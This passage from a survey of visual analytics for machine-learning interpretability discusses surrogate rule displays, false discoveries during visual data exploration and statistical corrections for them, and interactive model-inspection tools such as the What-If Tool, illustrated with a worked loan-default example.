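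*VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2021) combines random forests with boosted trees, which are trained one after another, each with more emphasis on the records the earlier ones got wrong. It is designed for a machine-learning specialist and a subject expert, such as a bank manager, to use together. The specialist chooses among 20 models and decides which features to keep, and the expert judges the rules. VisRuler draws each rule as a point in a projection that places rules with similar ranges close together, and the user selects a cluster to see its ranges as parallel coordinates.

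Filters also greatly reduce the number of rules people have to look through. In a loan example, hiding those that covered fewer than 20 customers removed 1,928 rules. The same example shows the limits of reading a single rule from a forest. Two rules that applied to a new customer gave opposite answers, one based on 12 similar customers who had been accepted and the other on 8 who had been rejected. Each rule accurately copied part of the model, but neither determined the result alone, because a forest combines the votes of all its trees.

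More recent tools try to show fewer rules on the screen. *RuleExplorer* (2024) starts with a grid of representative rules and lets the user zoom in on the rules they represent. It shows each rule's accuracy, its coverage and how much it differs from other rules, so an unusual rule can stand out even if it covers few records. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) groups whole trees that have similar rules and make similar predictions, then displays each group as a unit. Both make a forest easier to understand by condensing it, which again raises the question of how well the condensed version matches the model.

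### Can people read the rules?

The designers of all four main tools tested them on users.

| Tool | Participants | Questions or tasks per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleMatrix | 9 | 12 | 95% |
| Explainable Matrix | 13 | 4 | 65% |
| SuRE (tree display only) | 24 | 10 | 97% |
| VisRuler | 12 | 5 | 88% |

The percentages pool all the answers for each tool. They can't show which tool works best, because the questions differed and no study gave the same questions to people using another display. Most participants also had some background in computing or machine learning.

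The RuleMatrix questions were mainly about reading the display, such as finding which rule had the most support or where the model was most likely to be wrong. Participants took just under 15 minutes on average for all 12 tasks. When they matched a rule to the wrong written description, it was always because they had confused "29 < x" with "x < 29" in the text. The SuRE questions were similar. In one, people had to click on the node that covered the fewest loan applications.

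In the VisRuler study, answers were marked correct if they agreed with the designers' own analysis. Three of the 12 participants chose a different model from the designers in the second question. That choice led to a different answer to the third question, so they lost a mark on both.

Explainable Matrix had the lowest score, but it also had the most demanding questions. Ten of the 13 participants correctly identified the overall pattern in the rules, and ten found the feature that best explained one prediction. Only eight could pick the changes that would strengthen that prediction, and only six could pick the changes that might reverse it, even with a display built for that purpose. Popolin Neto attributes these results partly to the design and partly to the participants, only about 30% of whom were experts on random forests. The last question comes closest of any in these studies to testing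 whether people understand a model, because participants had to work out how a change to the input would alter the output.

Yuan, Barr and colleagues also watched seven people from a banking company (three data scientists, three research scientists and a software engineer) explore a loan model with SuRE for up to two hours. The participants almost never considered more than two conditions at once, although the tool also showed longer rules. They kept switching between the tree and the two lists, although the researchers had expected each person to settle on a favourite. Those who knew lending mostly used the tool to check their existing hunches.

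### What makes a rule easy to read?

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) ran a controlled experiment to test whether a grid is better than plain text for showing rules. They recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303. Everybody saw the same 18 rules about disease risk, each with up to three conditions. In an early trial, people had guessed the answers from what they knew about diabetes, so the researchers replaced feature names such as "age" with the names of minerals.

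One group read the rules as ordinary text. The other three groups saw them in a grid with one column per feature, with the conditions shown as text, graphics or both. Each person answered ten questions that counted toward the results. Five were about which prediction was most common under a given condition, and five were about which condition was most common for a given prediction. People took about 40 seconds per question with ordinary text. The table shows how much time the grids saved.

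| Grid | Finding the common prediction | Finding the common condition |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 18.4 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| Graphics | 19.4 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Both | 18.6 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

Lining up the features therefore nearly halved the time people took to answer the first kind of question. Replacing text with graphics made little further difference to that time, but saved about four seconds on the second kind. Accuracy was high with every layout and stayed within 3 percentage points of the accuracy with ordinary text. The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, and had correctly predicted that people would answer faster and that accuracy would not differ.

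This is good evidence that a grid helps people find information in a set of rules. It's weaker evidence that a grid helps them understand a model, since people could answer the questions by counting rows. The most common prediction among the rules that include high calcium may not be what the model predicts for a particular person with high calcium.

Other experiments compared ways of organizing the rules, with conflicting results. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people did better with tables than with trees or lists. But Yuan, Barr and colleagues cite one earlier study that found trees better than tables for following conditional logic, and another that found structured text better than both for matching specific conditions to an action. The best format may depend on the question. A table makes it easy to compare rules, while a tree groups rules that start with the same condition.

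Lakkaraju and colleagues also found that people interpreted rules faster and more accurately when each rule stood alone than when the rules formed a chain of "otherwise, if". This is evidence against ordered lists like the one in RuleMatrix, although their experiment used text without a diagram of the stream of records.

Lage and colleagues (2019) studied how three kinds of complexity in rules affect readers: the size of an explanation, the number of new concepts it defines, and how often it repeats the same terms. The lender could add a new concept by defining "insecure" as "rents and self-employed" and writing rules about insecure applicants. Each rule becomes shorter, but the reader has to remember the definition. In their experiments, new concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, so shortening rules by inventing labels may make the rules harder to use.

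### Can a readable rule be wrong about the model?

A surrogate is a separate model and may not work the way the original does. People are more likely to forget this when the surrogate is easy to read. Tools usually address this by showing the fidelity of each rule, so that readers know which ones to trust. RuleMatrix shows fidelity with circles that are green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below 50%. SuRE lets the user exclude every rule below a chosen fidelity.

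These figures expose a bad rule in a list that is good overall, but they don't show everything the list leaves out. In the lender's example, the rule about self-employed renters matches the model for 38 of 40 applicants (95%), and "everyone else repays" matches it for 154 of 160 (96%). Both would get a green circle. The six missed default predictions are only 4% of the second group, so they hardly affect its score, even though they are 14% of all the model's default predictions. A display could also show what share of the model's predictions of each outcome the rules account for.

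Requiring high fidelity can also leave some records without a rule. When Yuan, Barr and colleagues raised the minimum fidelity towards 90%, the share of records that the rules covered dropped markedly on all ten datasets. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (2024) says that rule extraction methods in general tend to favour predictive performance over coverage, which leaves many cases unexplained, and that overlapping rules can make the overall picture less clear.

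A harder problem is that a rule can match a model's predictions without reflecting how the model makes them. Suppose the lender's model ignores whether applicants rent or own their homes, and predicts default for every self-employed applicant who earns less than 40,000. If 38 of the 40 self-employed renters and 6 of the 20 self-employed owners earn less than that, the predictions are the same as in the table above. The rule about renting still has a fidelity of 96%, but it wrongly implies that a self-employed renter would get a better prediction after buying a home.

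The invented records in RuleMatrix wouldn't reveal this error because they imitate the original table, so self-employed renters with high incomes would be as rare among them as among the real applicants. Some researchers instead compare how much each feature contributes to the surrogate's predictions and to the model's. Here, that comparison would show that home contributes to only one of the two.

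The lender could also test the rule on the model itself by changing "rent" to "own" in a self-employed renter's record and running the model again. RuleMatrix allows this because users can enter any record and see the original model's prediction. SuRE did not let users change the thresholds in its rules. The bank's staff noticed this, and six of the 53 questions that the researchers classified were about what would happen if a threshold or a value were different.

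## When is a pattern on the screen false?

A rule can have high confidence and lift in the loan table and still fail for the next 200 applicants. It may hold in the table only by chance, or because of an attribute the lender hasn't looked at. A chart can also show a pattern that disappears when the analyst draws the same records slightly differently.

### How exploring multiplies comparisons

Suppose the lender adds ten two-valued columns that have nothing to do with default, such as whether the applicant's birthday falls on an odd or an even date, or whether the applicant is left-handed. The ten columns define 20 groups with one condition. They also form 45 pairs, and each pair defines four groups with two conditions, such as "odd birthday and left-handed". That adds 180 groups, for a total of 200.

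In a 5% test, the lender works out how often chance alone would produce a default rate at least as unusual as the group's, and accepts the finding if the answer is 5% or less. About 10 of the 200 groups would pass, and all of those findings would be false.

The probability of at least one false find in k independent tests is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 40% for 10 looks and 64% for 20. Groups in a real table overlap, so the tests aren't independent and the exact probability differs. The expected number of false finds stays the same, but they tend to come in clusters. If people with odd birthdays happen to default more often, several smaller groups of people with odd birthdays probably will too, and the lender may mistake this for confirmation.

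People exploring charts usually run no statistical tests, but they still face what statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem when they notice the charts that look unusual and pass over the rest. In *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, Zgraggen (2018) gives the example of a charity worker who looks at ten years of records, all randomly generated, on whether new donors gave again. Nine years look alike, but in 2016 noticeably more people gave again, and a test of that year alone puts the probability of such a result by chance at 0.028. The worker wrongly credits the USB drives that the charity sent out as gifts that year.

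### How many findings are false?

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used invented data in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* so that they could check people's findings against the truth. The tables described shoppers or sleepers and had 10 or 12 attributes. The software paired the attributes at random and gave each pair a correlation of random strength. Attributes from different pairs were unrelated, so a table with 12 attributes had six real relationships among 66 possible ones.

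The participants were 28 university students who had taken at least introductory statistics. Each got a different table of 300 or 1,000 records and up to 15 minutes to explore it with linked bar charts and heat maps. The researchers told the students that the data was a small but representative sample and asked them to write down "any reliable observations" about the wider population. The students wrote down 155 observations that the researchers could score. The counts below are calculated from the averages per student.

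| Finding | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

On average, 62.5% of a student's findings were wrong, which is where the study's widely cited "over 60%" comes from. Among claims that a pattern existed, the average was 74%. Students who rated their statistical knowledge higher weren't significantly more accurate, although 28 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

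These percentages depend heavily on how many real relationships the tables contained. Only about one in ten pairs of attributes was related, so someone who called random pairs related would be wrong about 90% of the time. In a table with more real relationships, a smaller share of the same students' claims would probably have been false. Zgraggen also warns that the error rate may vary greatly between people, tools and datasets.

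In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object that the students faced no penalty for a false finding, and so had no reason to be cautious, and that the charts showed no uncertainty. They contrast the result with an experiment by Battle and Heer in which people used the charting program Tableau to answer specific questions and got at most 25% wrong. However, that figure is the share of answers that were wrong, while the students' figure is the share of freely chosen claims that were false.

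In an experiment, Sarma and colleagues showed 180 people 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores, and people had to mark the regions that were profitable on average. About 70% of the regions were not. People gained 50 points for marking a profitable region and lost 150 for marking an unprofitable one. If they left a region unmarked, they gained 10 points if it was unprofitable and lost 40 if it was profitable. With these payoffs, it makes sense to mark a region only if it has at least a 64% chance of being profitable.

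The group that saw a dot for each store made more false marks than a program that tested each region separately without correcting for the number of regions. The other two groups, which saw the average with either an interval or a curve to show its uncertainty, made fewer than that program. No group did as well as a program that made the correction, and people didn't become stricter when there were more charts.

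Showing uncertainty helped, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the payoffs did, because every participant had them. The task was also easier than free exploration in one respect, because participants had a single question and could see how many charts they were judging.

*Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) tested a different approach with 80 people, half of whom drew the relationship they expected before they saw each scatterplot. In this group, 47.2% of the reported relationships were false, compared with 53.5% in the other group. But the researchers had set the true relationships to match what a separate group of 40 people believed on average, so relying on prior beliefs was likely to help. A lender who is wrongly prejudiced against renters might do worse with this method.

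### When a third attribute reverses the trend

Collecting more records weakens chance patterns but doesn't remove confounding, in which a third attribute creates a misleading relationship between two others. Suppose the lender gave 60 of the 200 applicants a financial adviser and wants to know whether the advice reduced defaults.

| Job | Defaults with an adviser | Defaults without an adviser |
|---|---|---|
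| Self-employed | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Salaried | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 120 (13%) |
| All | 22 of 60 (37%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |

Within each job group, applicants with an adviser defaulted less often than those without. Across all applicants, however, those with an adviser defaulted almost twice as often, which makes the advice look harmful. The trend reverses because the lender mostly gave advisers to self-employed applicants, who default more often anyway. Self-employed applicants make up two-thirds of those with an adviser but a seventh of those without. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

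The lender can expose the false pattern by charting advice against default separately for each stratum, or group defined by the third attribute. Both charts would have a shorter bar for applicants with an adviser. A mosaic plot would also show the reason, because its tiles would show how many of the advised applicants were self-employed.

Matute and Linsen built this kind of splitting into their star coordinates for sleep apnea. The user can split the plot by a category or by ranges of a number, then split each part again. Splitting by two genders and three age bands produced six plots, which showed more moderate to severe cases among older people. Matute and Linsen treat a large difference between the split and unsplit results as evidence of confounding. Such a difference can also mean that the relationship really differs between groups, as the effect of self-employment does between renters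 and owners in the loan table. In the adviser example, the two job groups agree with each other and contradict the total, which points to confounding.

Splitting works only if the table contains the attribute responsible for the pattern, and every split creates smaller groups and more comparisons. Only 20 self-employed applicants had no adviser. If 10 of them had defaulted instead of 12, the difference in that group would disappear. The split table therefore gives good reason to doubt that advice does harm, but only weak evidence that it helps.

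### Bin edges and axis order

The choice of bins can create a trend or hide one. Suppose the lender has 40 applicants under 40, with these defaults:

| Age | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 10 | 2 |
| 25–29 | 10 | 6 |
| 30–34 | 10 | 2 |
| 35–39 | 10 | 6 |

If the lender splits borrowers at age 30, both bins have a default rate of 40%, and age appears not to matter. If the lender splits them at 25 and 35, the rates are 20%, 40% and 60%, and default appears to rise steadily with age. The five-year bins support neither conclusion. An analyst can guard against this by moving the bin edges and checking whether the pattern remains, but choosing the most striking version afterwards can also turn up a chance pattern.

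Blumenschein (2020) notes in *Pattern Driven Design of Visualizations for High Dimensional Data* that a design that helps with one task can make another impossible. In parallel coordinates, for example, the order of the axes determines which attributes can be compared directly. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, but a row of ten axes puts only nine of them side by side. Five well-chosen orders would show every pair, but also give the analyst 45 opportunities to notice a pattern that arose by chance.

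The order of categories along one axis can create a pattern too. If the lender sorts a bar chart of eight towns' default rates from lowest to highest, the bars will rise steadily even when the towns differ only by chance.

Software can detect some misleading designs. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) found that general models that accept both images and text were best at detecting misleading real-world charts, while rule-based checks and specially trained classifiers did better on synthetic ones. But checking a finished chart can't show how it would look with different bin edges, because that requires the original records.

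### Testing on new records

The safest remedy for chance patterns is to test a finding on records that were not used to produce it. The lender could explore 100 of the loans and hold out the other 100 for testing.

Zgraggen and colleagues translated every finding that students reported into a statistical test. They ran the tests on the data the findings came from, then on a newly generated table of the same size, and compared the results. They also rewatched each session with the student, using eye-tracking data, to identify comparisons the student had made but not reported. They found 620 of these, four for every reported finding.

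| Test | Average share of accepted patterns that were false |
|---|---|
| None (the students' own judgement) | 74% |
| Same data, corrected for reported findings only | 11% |
| Same data, corrected for all comparisons | 6% |
| New data | 5% |

Most of the improvement came from running any test at all. In theory, ignoring the unreported comparisons will let through too many false patterns, and the 11% is consistent with that. But with 28 students, that figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the experiment can't reliably separate the last three rows.

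Holding out records also makes real patterns harder to confirm, because each half of the table is smaller. Once the lender has seen the held-out results and revised a finding, those records are no longer new. Using a fresh sample for every finding would be safe but impractical, according to *VizRec* (2018). New records don't remove confounding either. If the lender keeps giving advisers mainly to self-employed people, the advice will look harmful in the new data too.

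### Correcting for the number of looks

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 groups, each would have to meet a 0.025% threshold, which keeps the probability of any false find at or below 5%. De Heide considers such strict control useful for confirmation but often too conservative for discovery.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every finding up to the last one within its limit. For five p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass, while only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

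Strong patterns remain significant after either correction. If default were unrelated to home and job, the probability of 28 or more defaults among the 40 self-employed renters would be less than one in a billion. Multiplied by the 323 selections the lender could have brushed, it would still be less than one in three million.

For weaker patterns, the correction depends on an accurate count of the comparisons. *VizRec* also points out that standard corrections assume a list of tests fixed in advance, but an explorer chooses each chart after seeing the last one. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes a method that works during exploration and counts every chart as a hypothesis unless the user specifies otherwise. This can undercount comparisons, because one chart may contain several. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides,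 Henelius and colleagues, 2023) addresses comparisons both within and between views.

Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, argues that the corrections' theoretical guarantee applies to few real experiments, partly because researchers choose which comparisons to count. This is a reason to distrust the exact error rate, but not to skip the correction. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, calls researchers' arguments for uncorrected tests fallacious.

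### Hiding the real plot in a lineup

Buja and colleagues proposed the lineup protocol, which tests a visual pattern without a formula. For a chart of home against default, it would work like this:

1. Shuffle the outcome column 19 times, so that outcomes no longer have any connection to homes.
2. Draw the same chart for the real table and the 19 shuffled ones, and arrange them in random order.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the real chart to pick the one that stands out.

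If home and default are unrelated, the observer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real chart, so a correct pick is significant at the 5% level. Two observers who choose independently would have a 1 in 400 chance of both picking it.

Koonchanok and colleagues point out that believable decoys can be hard to create. In a map, for example, neighbouring places tend to have similar values. Shuffling destroys that similarity, so the real map stands out even if it contains nothing of interest. There may also be several reasonable ways to create decoys, and each needs its own lineup. In the adviser example, if all the outcomes were shuffled together, confounding would make the real chart stand out. Shuffling them separately within each job group would better test whether the advice made a difference.

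### Keeping a log of what was examined

Zgraggen added a "risk gauge" to an analysis tool. It automatically lists the hypotheses the user has explored, with their p-values and effect sizes, and shows how much of the allowance for false discoveries remains. For a finding that is not significant, it estimates how much more data would make it significant.

Clicks don't show what a person compared. Someone looking at two age charts may be comparing their averages, shapes or spreads. Zgraggen trained a simple program to use what students said aloud to identify which of five kinds of comparison they had made, and it was right 68% of the time. Analysts may also make some comparisons without realizing it. Gadhave (2024) describes interactive analysis in general as often ad hoc and hard to capture or reproduce.

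### Does exploration have to be right?

One reply is that exploration is supposed to produce hypotheses, not conclusions. If the lender finds ten chance patterns and five real ones and tests all 15 on next year's loans, testing the false ones wastes only some time. The statistician John Tukey, who popularized exploratory data analysis in the 1960s, compared exploration to a detective developing hunches and formal testing to a jury reaching a verdict.

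This is a good defence of exploration as long as the testing takes place, but about three-quarters of Zgraggen's students never mentioned wanting to verify a finding with a statistical test, although the instructions had asked for reliable observations. Professionals disagree about the purpose of exploration. *Futzing and Moseying* (2018) reports interviews with 30 analysts, some of whom considered "finding something interesting" a valid goal, while others explicitly rejected it.

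Hullman and Gelman (2021) argue in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference* that exploratory and confirmatory analysis are hard to separate in practice. Tukey described an intermediate stage, "rough confirmatory analysis", in which the analyst judges how far to believe what the charts appear to show. A chart can surprise analysts only if it differs from what they expected, so even free exploration involves checking data against a model. Hullman and Gelman suggest that software should let analysts state that expectation and compare the real data with it directly. For example, the lender could specify that renters and owners default equally often, and see how much the two rates would differ by chance.

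## How do people inspect a trained model interactively?

The lender's 200 loans are a sample, so a pattern in them may be due to chance. But the lender can run a trained model on any record, real or invented, as often as they like. If adding 5,000 to an applicant's income lowers the score, that is a fact about the model and needs no significance test. The lender still has to estimate the model's accuracy from a sample.

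Most of the tools below treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) argue for this approach in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*. Many people believe that simplifying a model to make it easier to understand also makes it less accurate. Black-box inspection avoids any such loss because it leaves the model unchanged.

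### Adding the model's output to the table

The analyst first runs the model on every record and adds the results to the table as new columns. For three of the applicants, the four-row loan model gives these results:

| Home | Job | Outcome | Score | Prediction | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Self-employed | Repaid | 0.70 | Default | 70% | False alarm |
| Rent | Salaried | Defaulted | 0.20 | Repay | 80% | Missed default |
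| Own | Salaried | Repaid | 0.075 | Repay | 92.5% | None |

Confidence here is the probability that the model assigns to the label it chose. Score and confidence are quantitative, while prediction and error are categorical, so the longer table is still mixed data. The lender can explore it with the same displays as before, for instance by brushing the missed defaults to see those applicants' ages and incomes.

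The What-If Tool, a free program from Google, works this way. Users can position, colour or group records by any attribute, score or error (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, *The What-If Tool*, 2019). Sorting the loans by actual and predicted outcome gives four groups: 28 correctly predicted defaults, 12 false alarms, 22 missed defaults and 138 correctly predicted repayments. An earlier tool, ModelTracker (2015), also combined a view of individual records with performance figures, and highlighted similar records that the model had classified differently.

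What people want to know about a model goes beyond its errors. For Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners listed the questions they would ask one. The answers fell into six kinds, from why a house got its predicted price to where the model is likely to be wrong. Grouped by what the question is about, the main methods are:

| Question about | Example | Method |
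|---|---|---|
| One prediction | What would change this applicant's label? | Edit the record, or search for a counterfactual |
| One attribute | How does the score depend on job? | Partial dependence and individual curves |
| One subgroup | Is the model wrong more often about renters? | Error rates by group |
| The whole model | Which features matter most? | Feature curves, importance rankings, surrogate rules |
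| Two models | Where do they disagree? | Plot one model's scores against the other's |

### Questioning one prediction

The most direct method is to edit a record and run the model again. Wexler and colleagues used a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One person had a capital gain of $3,411 and a score of 0.336, so the network predicted an income below $50,000. When the researchers changed the gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991.

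Another method divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. Gamut, a research prototype from Microsoft, does this for additive models, such as the pneumonia model described earlier. In a talk on Gamut, Drucker, Head and colleagues (2019) compared two houses with predicted prices of $190,606 and $188,620. One house's quality rating of 8 adds $22,295 to its predicted price, while the other's rating of 6 subtracts $14,340. Other features roughly offset this $36,635 gap, so the two predictions are almost equal.

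### Searching for a counterfactual

Editing by hand tests only the changes a user thinks of. In a counterfactual search, the user specifies the prediction they want and the software looks for the smallest change that produces it. If x is the original record and x′ is a candidate, the software solves

minimize d(x, x′) subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x)

where the distance is a weighted sum over the attributes:

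d(x, x′) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_Pd_P

The loan model predicts that a self-employed renter will default. Changing either home or job lowers the score to 20% and flips the label, so the two changes tie when their weights are equal. If the applicant considers a new job three times as hard to get as a new home, the lender can set the job weight to 3 and the home weight to 1, and the search will return "own a home".

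A user can also lock an attribute, which removes every candidate with a different value for it. Age is an obvious choice because people can't become younger. If the lender locks both home and job, the search finds no candidates, because this model ignores age and income. The search shows only how the model's predictions change, so it doesn't establish that buying a home would make anyone more likely to repay.

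*GAM Coach* (2023) uses counterfactuals with the aim of helping people affected by a model's decision understand the decision and find out what they could do to change it.

The What-If Tool looks for the most similar existing record with a different prediction, so the combination of values is certain to be possible. The distance between two numbers is their difference divided by the standard deviation. The distance between two different labels is the probability that two randomly chosen records share a label on that attribute. For the loans, this probability is 0.5 for home and 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 for job.

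Gower's distance can give a different answer. Suppose the self-employed renter is 30, and two applicants with the same income have the prediction "repay". If ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, their standard deviation is about 14.4 years, and the distances are:

| Difference from the original applicant | What-If Tool | Gower |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years older and salaried | 0.69 + 0.58 = 1.27 | (0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.30 |
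| Owns a home and is salaried | 0.50 + 0.58 = 1.08 | (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50 |

The What-If Tool would return the homeowner, and Gower's distance would return the older renter. Users of the What-If Tool can combine the differences by adding them or by taking the straight-line distance, but Wexler and colleagues describe no control for weighting or locking an attribute.

The distance rule also affects one of the case studies. MIT students trained a model on Boston police records to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person they had stopped. The students had planned to study age, race and gender, but they noticed that for many stops, the nearest record with the opposite prediction differed only in the date, time and officer involved. They concluded that the officer was the most important feature.

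This conclusion goes further than the evidence. If a police force had 500 equally active officers, two random stops would involve the same officer with probability 0.002, so a different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance. The search would then favour records that differ in the officer over records that differ in race. The students found that changing the officer could flip a prediction, but a nearest-record search with this distance can't show that the officer mattered more than race. Their model also only imitated police decisions, so they would need to check how well it matched those decisions before drawing conclusions about the police.

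### Following one attribute

To see how a model uses one feature, the software can change that feature in a record, keep everything else fixed, and plot the scores. For record i, this individual curve is

cᵢ(v) = f(v, oᵢ)

where f is the model, v is the value given to the feature, and oᵢ stands for the record's other values. Partial dependence is the average of these curves over all n records:

PD(v) = (c₁(v) + c₂(v) + … + cₙ(v)) / n

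For job in the loan table, the software sets all 200 applicants to self-employed and averages their scores, then does the same with salaried.

| Job set to | Score for the 100 renters | Score for the 100 owners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Salaried | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Effect of self-employment | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.31 |

The average effect is 0.31, but no applicant's score changes by that amount. The effect is 0.50 for renters, who are half of the applicants, and 0.125 for owners, who are the other half. An analyst who saw only the average would underestimate the effect for renters and overestimate it for owners. The individual curves form two separate bundles, so the difference is immediately visible.

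Partial dependence also differs from a simple comparison of default rates. Self-employed applicants defaulted 53% of the time and salaried ones 13%, a gap of 40 percentage points. The gap is partly because self-employed applicants are more likely to rent. Partial dependence removes that part by using the same mix of housing types for both jobs.

Hohman and colleagues point out that partial dependence assumes uncorrelated features. To plot age, for example, the software sets every applicant's age to 20, including those who earn 100,000. The training data may include nobody like that, so the model's score for such a person could be close to arbitrary, but it still counts towards the average. The curves of an additive model don't depend on features being uncorrelated, because they are the model itself.

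Prospector, an early tool built around partial dependence curves, let users explore the curves, inspect a single record, and adjust its values while watching the prediction. *Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) describes the tool and evaluates it in a case study with data scientists who were improving models that predict the onset of diabetes from medical records.

The What-If Tool plots both kinds of curve. In the census example, the curves showed that the neural network gave lower scores to people with small capital gains than to people with large gains or none. Editing one value had missed this pattern, which explained why the nearest high-income match for the person with a gain of $3,411 had a gain of zero. About 90% of people in the dataset had no capital gain, so the network had apparently learned to treat zero as uninformative.

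A curve can also reveal a bug. A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 test records and a model already in use. The researcher had expected one feature to matter a lot, but its curve was completely flat for every record they looked at. They checked the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model. A flat partial dependence plot would have been weaker evidence, because a feature that raises the score for half the records and lowers it equally for the rest also has a flat average.

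### Comparing errors between subgroups

The four-row loan model is wrong about 34 of 200 applicants, or 17%. Splitting the errors by home and job shows who bears them.

| Group | Wrong predictions | Error rate | False alarms among those who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, self-employed | 12 of 40 | 30% | 12 of 12 |
| Rent, salaried | 12 of 60 | 20% | 0 of 48 |
| Own, self-employed | 4 of 20 | 20% | 0 of 16 |
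| Own, salaried | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | 0 of 74 |

The last column matters most to applicants. The model wrongly predicts default for every self-employed renter who repaid, and for nobody else. The lender would miss this by comparing only error rates, since 30% and 20% don't look very different.

The What-If Tool produces such tables for groups defined by one or two features. To explain why combining features matters, Wexler and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that three commercial systems for classifying faces performed worst on women with darker skin. Users may not know which groups to check, so FairVis (2019) suggests subgroups for them to examine.

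Other tools compare explanations of a model's predictions instead of its errors. *SUBPLEX* (2020) lets users compare these explanations across subgroups. This is useful because, as *Summarize with Caution* (2022) warns, an average of feature contributions can hide harmful behaviour towards one group, such as older patients.

Searching subgroups for errors also brings back the multiple comparisons problem, especially when the groups are small. For example, the 20% error rate for self-employed owners comes from just four mistakes.

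### Looking at the whole model

For additive models, Gamut links the feature curves to the data table and to a chart of how each feature contributes to one record's prediction. For other models, an analyst can rank the features by importance or fit surrogate rules, but these methods carry the risks already described.

An analyst may also want to change how the model's scores become labels. The loan model predicts default above a threshold of 50%, which gives 12 false alarms and 22 missed defaults. Lowering the threshold to 15% gives 76 false alarms and 6 missed defaults. If a missed default costs the lender N times as much as a false alarm, the lower threshold is better when

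6N + 76 < 22N + 12

which means N > 4. The What-If Tool does this calculation automatically once the user enters the relative cost of the two errors. It can also set a separate threshold for each group. In the census example, the tool raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women so that similar shares of both would get the high-income label.

In Wexler and colleagues' first design, the plot of individual records rearranged itself whenever a user moved a threshold. Users found the constant movement confusing and the tool slower, so the team replaced the plot with summary tables and curves. These users preferred a view that stayed still, although instant feedback helps when people brush a chart.

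### Comparing two models

To compare two models, an analyst can plot each record with one model's score on each axis. Records that the models score the same lie on the diagonal. Suppose the lender compares the four-row model with the simpler one that uses only home and scores every renter 40% and every owner 10%. Self-employed renters lie furthest from the diagonal, at 70% on one axis and 40% on the other, so they are the records to examine first. Uber's Manifold, a tool the company used on models in production, also compared models by their outputs. It combined a scatterplot of the results with a table that helped users find the features behind a difference.

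In another What-If Tool case study, a software engineer compared two models that predicted a patient's later health measurement from an earlier one. The first model's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the training data and traced this to a bug that had swapped the first and last measurements. The same code had prepared the test data, so the usual error figures looked reasonable even though the model was solving a different problem.

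### How data scientists form beliefs about a model

Hohman and colleagues studied 12 professional data scientists as they used Gamut. Each wrote down questions about the data and model before seeing the tool, then tried to answer those and some prepared questions while thinking aloud. The sessions lasted about an hour and a half.

The participants used explanations to find faults, to communicate with colleagues, and often to learn about the data, which could matter more to them than deploying a model. They relied on interaction so heavily that they couldn't imagine Gamut without it, and some asked to use Gamut in their own work. But Drucker and colleagues also reported that participants were eager to rationalize the explanations, which is a serious weakness in someone looking for mistakes. For example, a person who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia could invent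 a medical reason for it instead of investigating.

In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) describe forming beliefs about a model as sensemaking, in which people build a mental model of how a system behaves. They developed a framework for this process, showed how existing tools fit into it, and used it to design AIFinnity, a tool for models that combine images and text. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using AIFinnity to choose an image-captioning model. Cabrera and colleagues found that the tool's workflow matched how the participants thought and let them discover and check a variety of model behaviours.

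The participants' work unsurprisingly followed the framework, since their tool was designed around it. A stronger test would be to observe people using ordinary tools, or to check whether those who followed the process ended up with more accurate beliefs.

### From inspecting a model to changing it

People often inspect a model to improve it. *GAM Changer* (2021) lets users edit an additive model on screen, so a doctor could correct a misleading curve without retraining the model.

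In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (July 2026), Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues examined how often this step happens. They studied 184 papers presented at the main visualization conference between 2016 and 2025, each describing a tool for working with machine-learned models. They recorded what users could see and do, and whether the paper reported a change to the data, the model or its use.

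| Change reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
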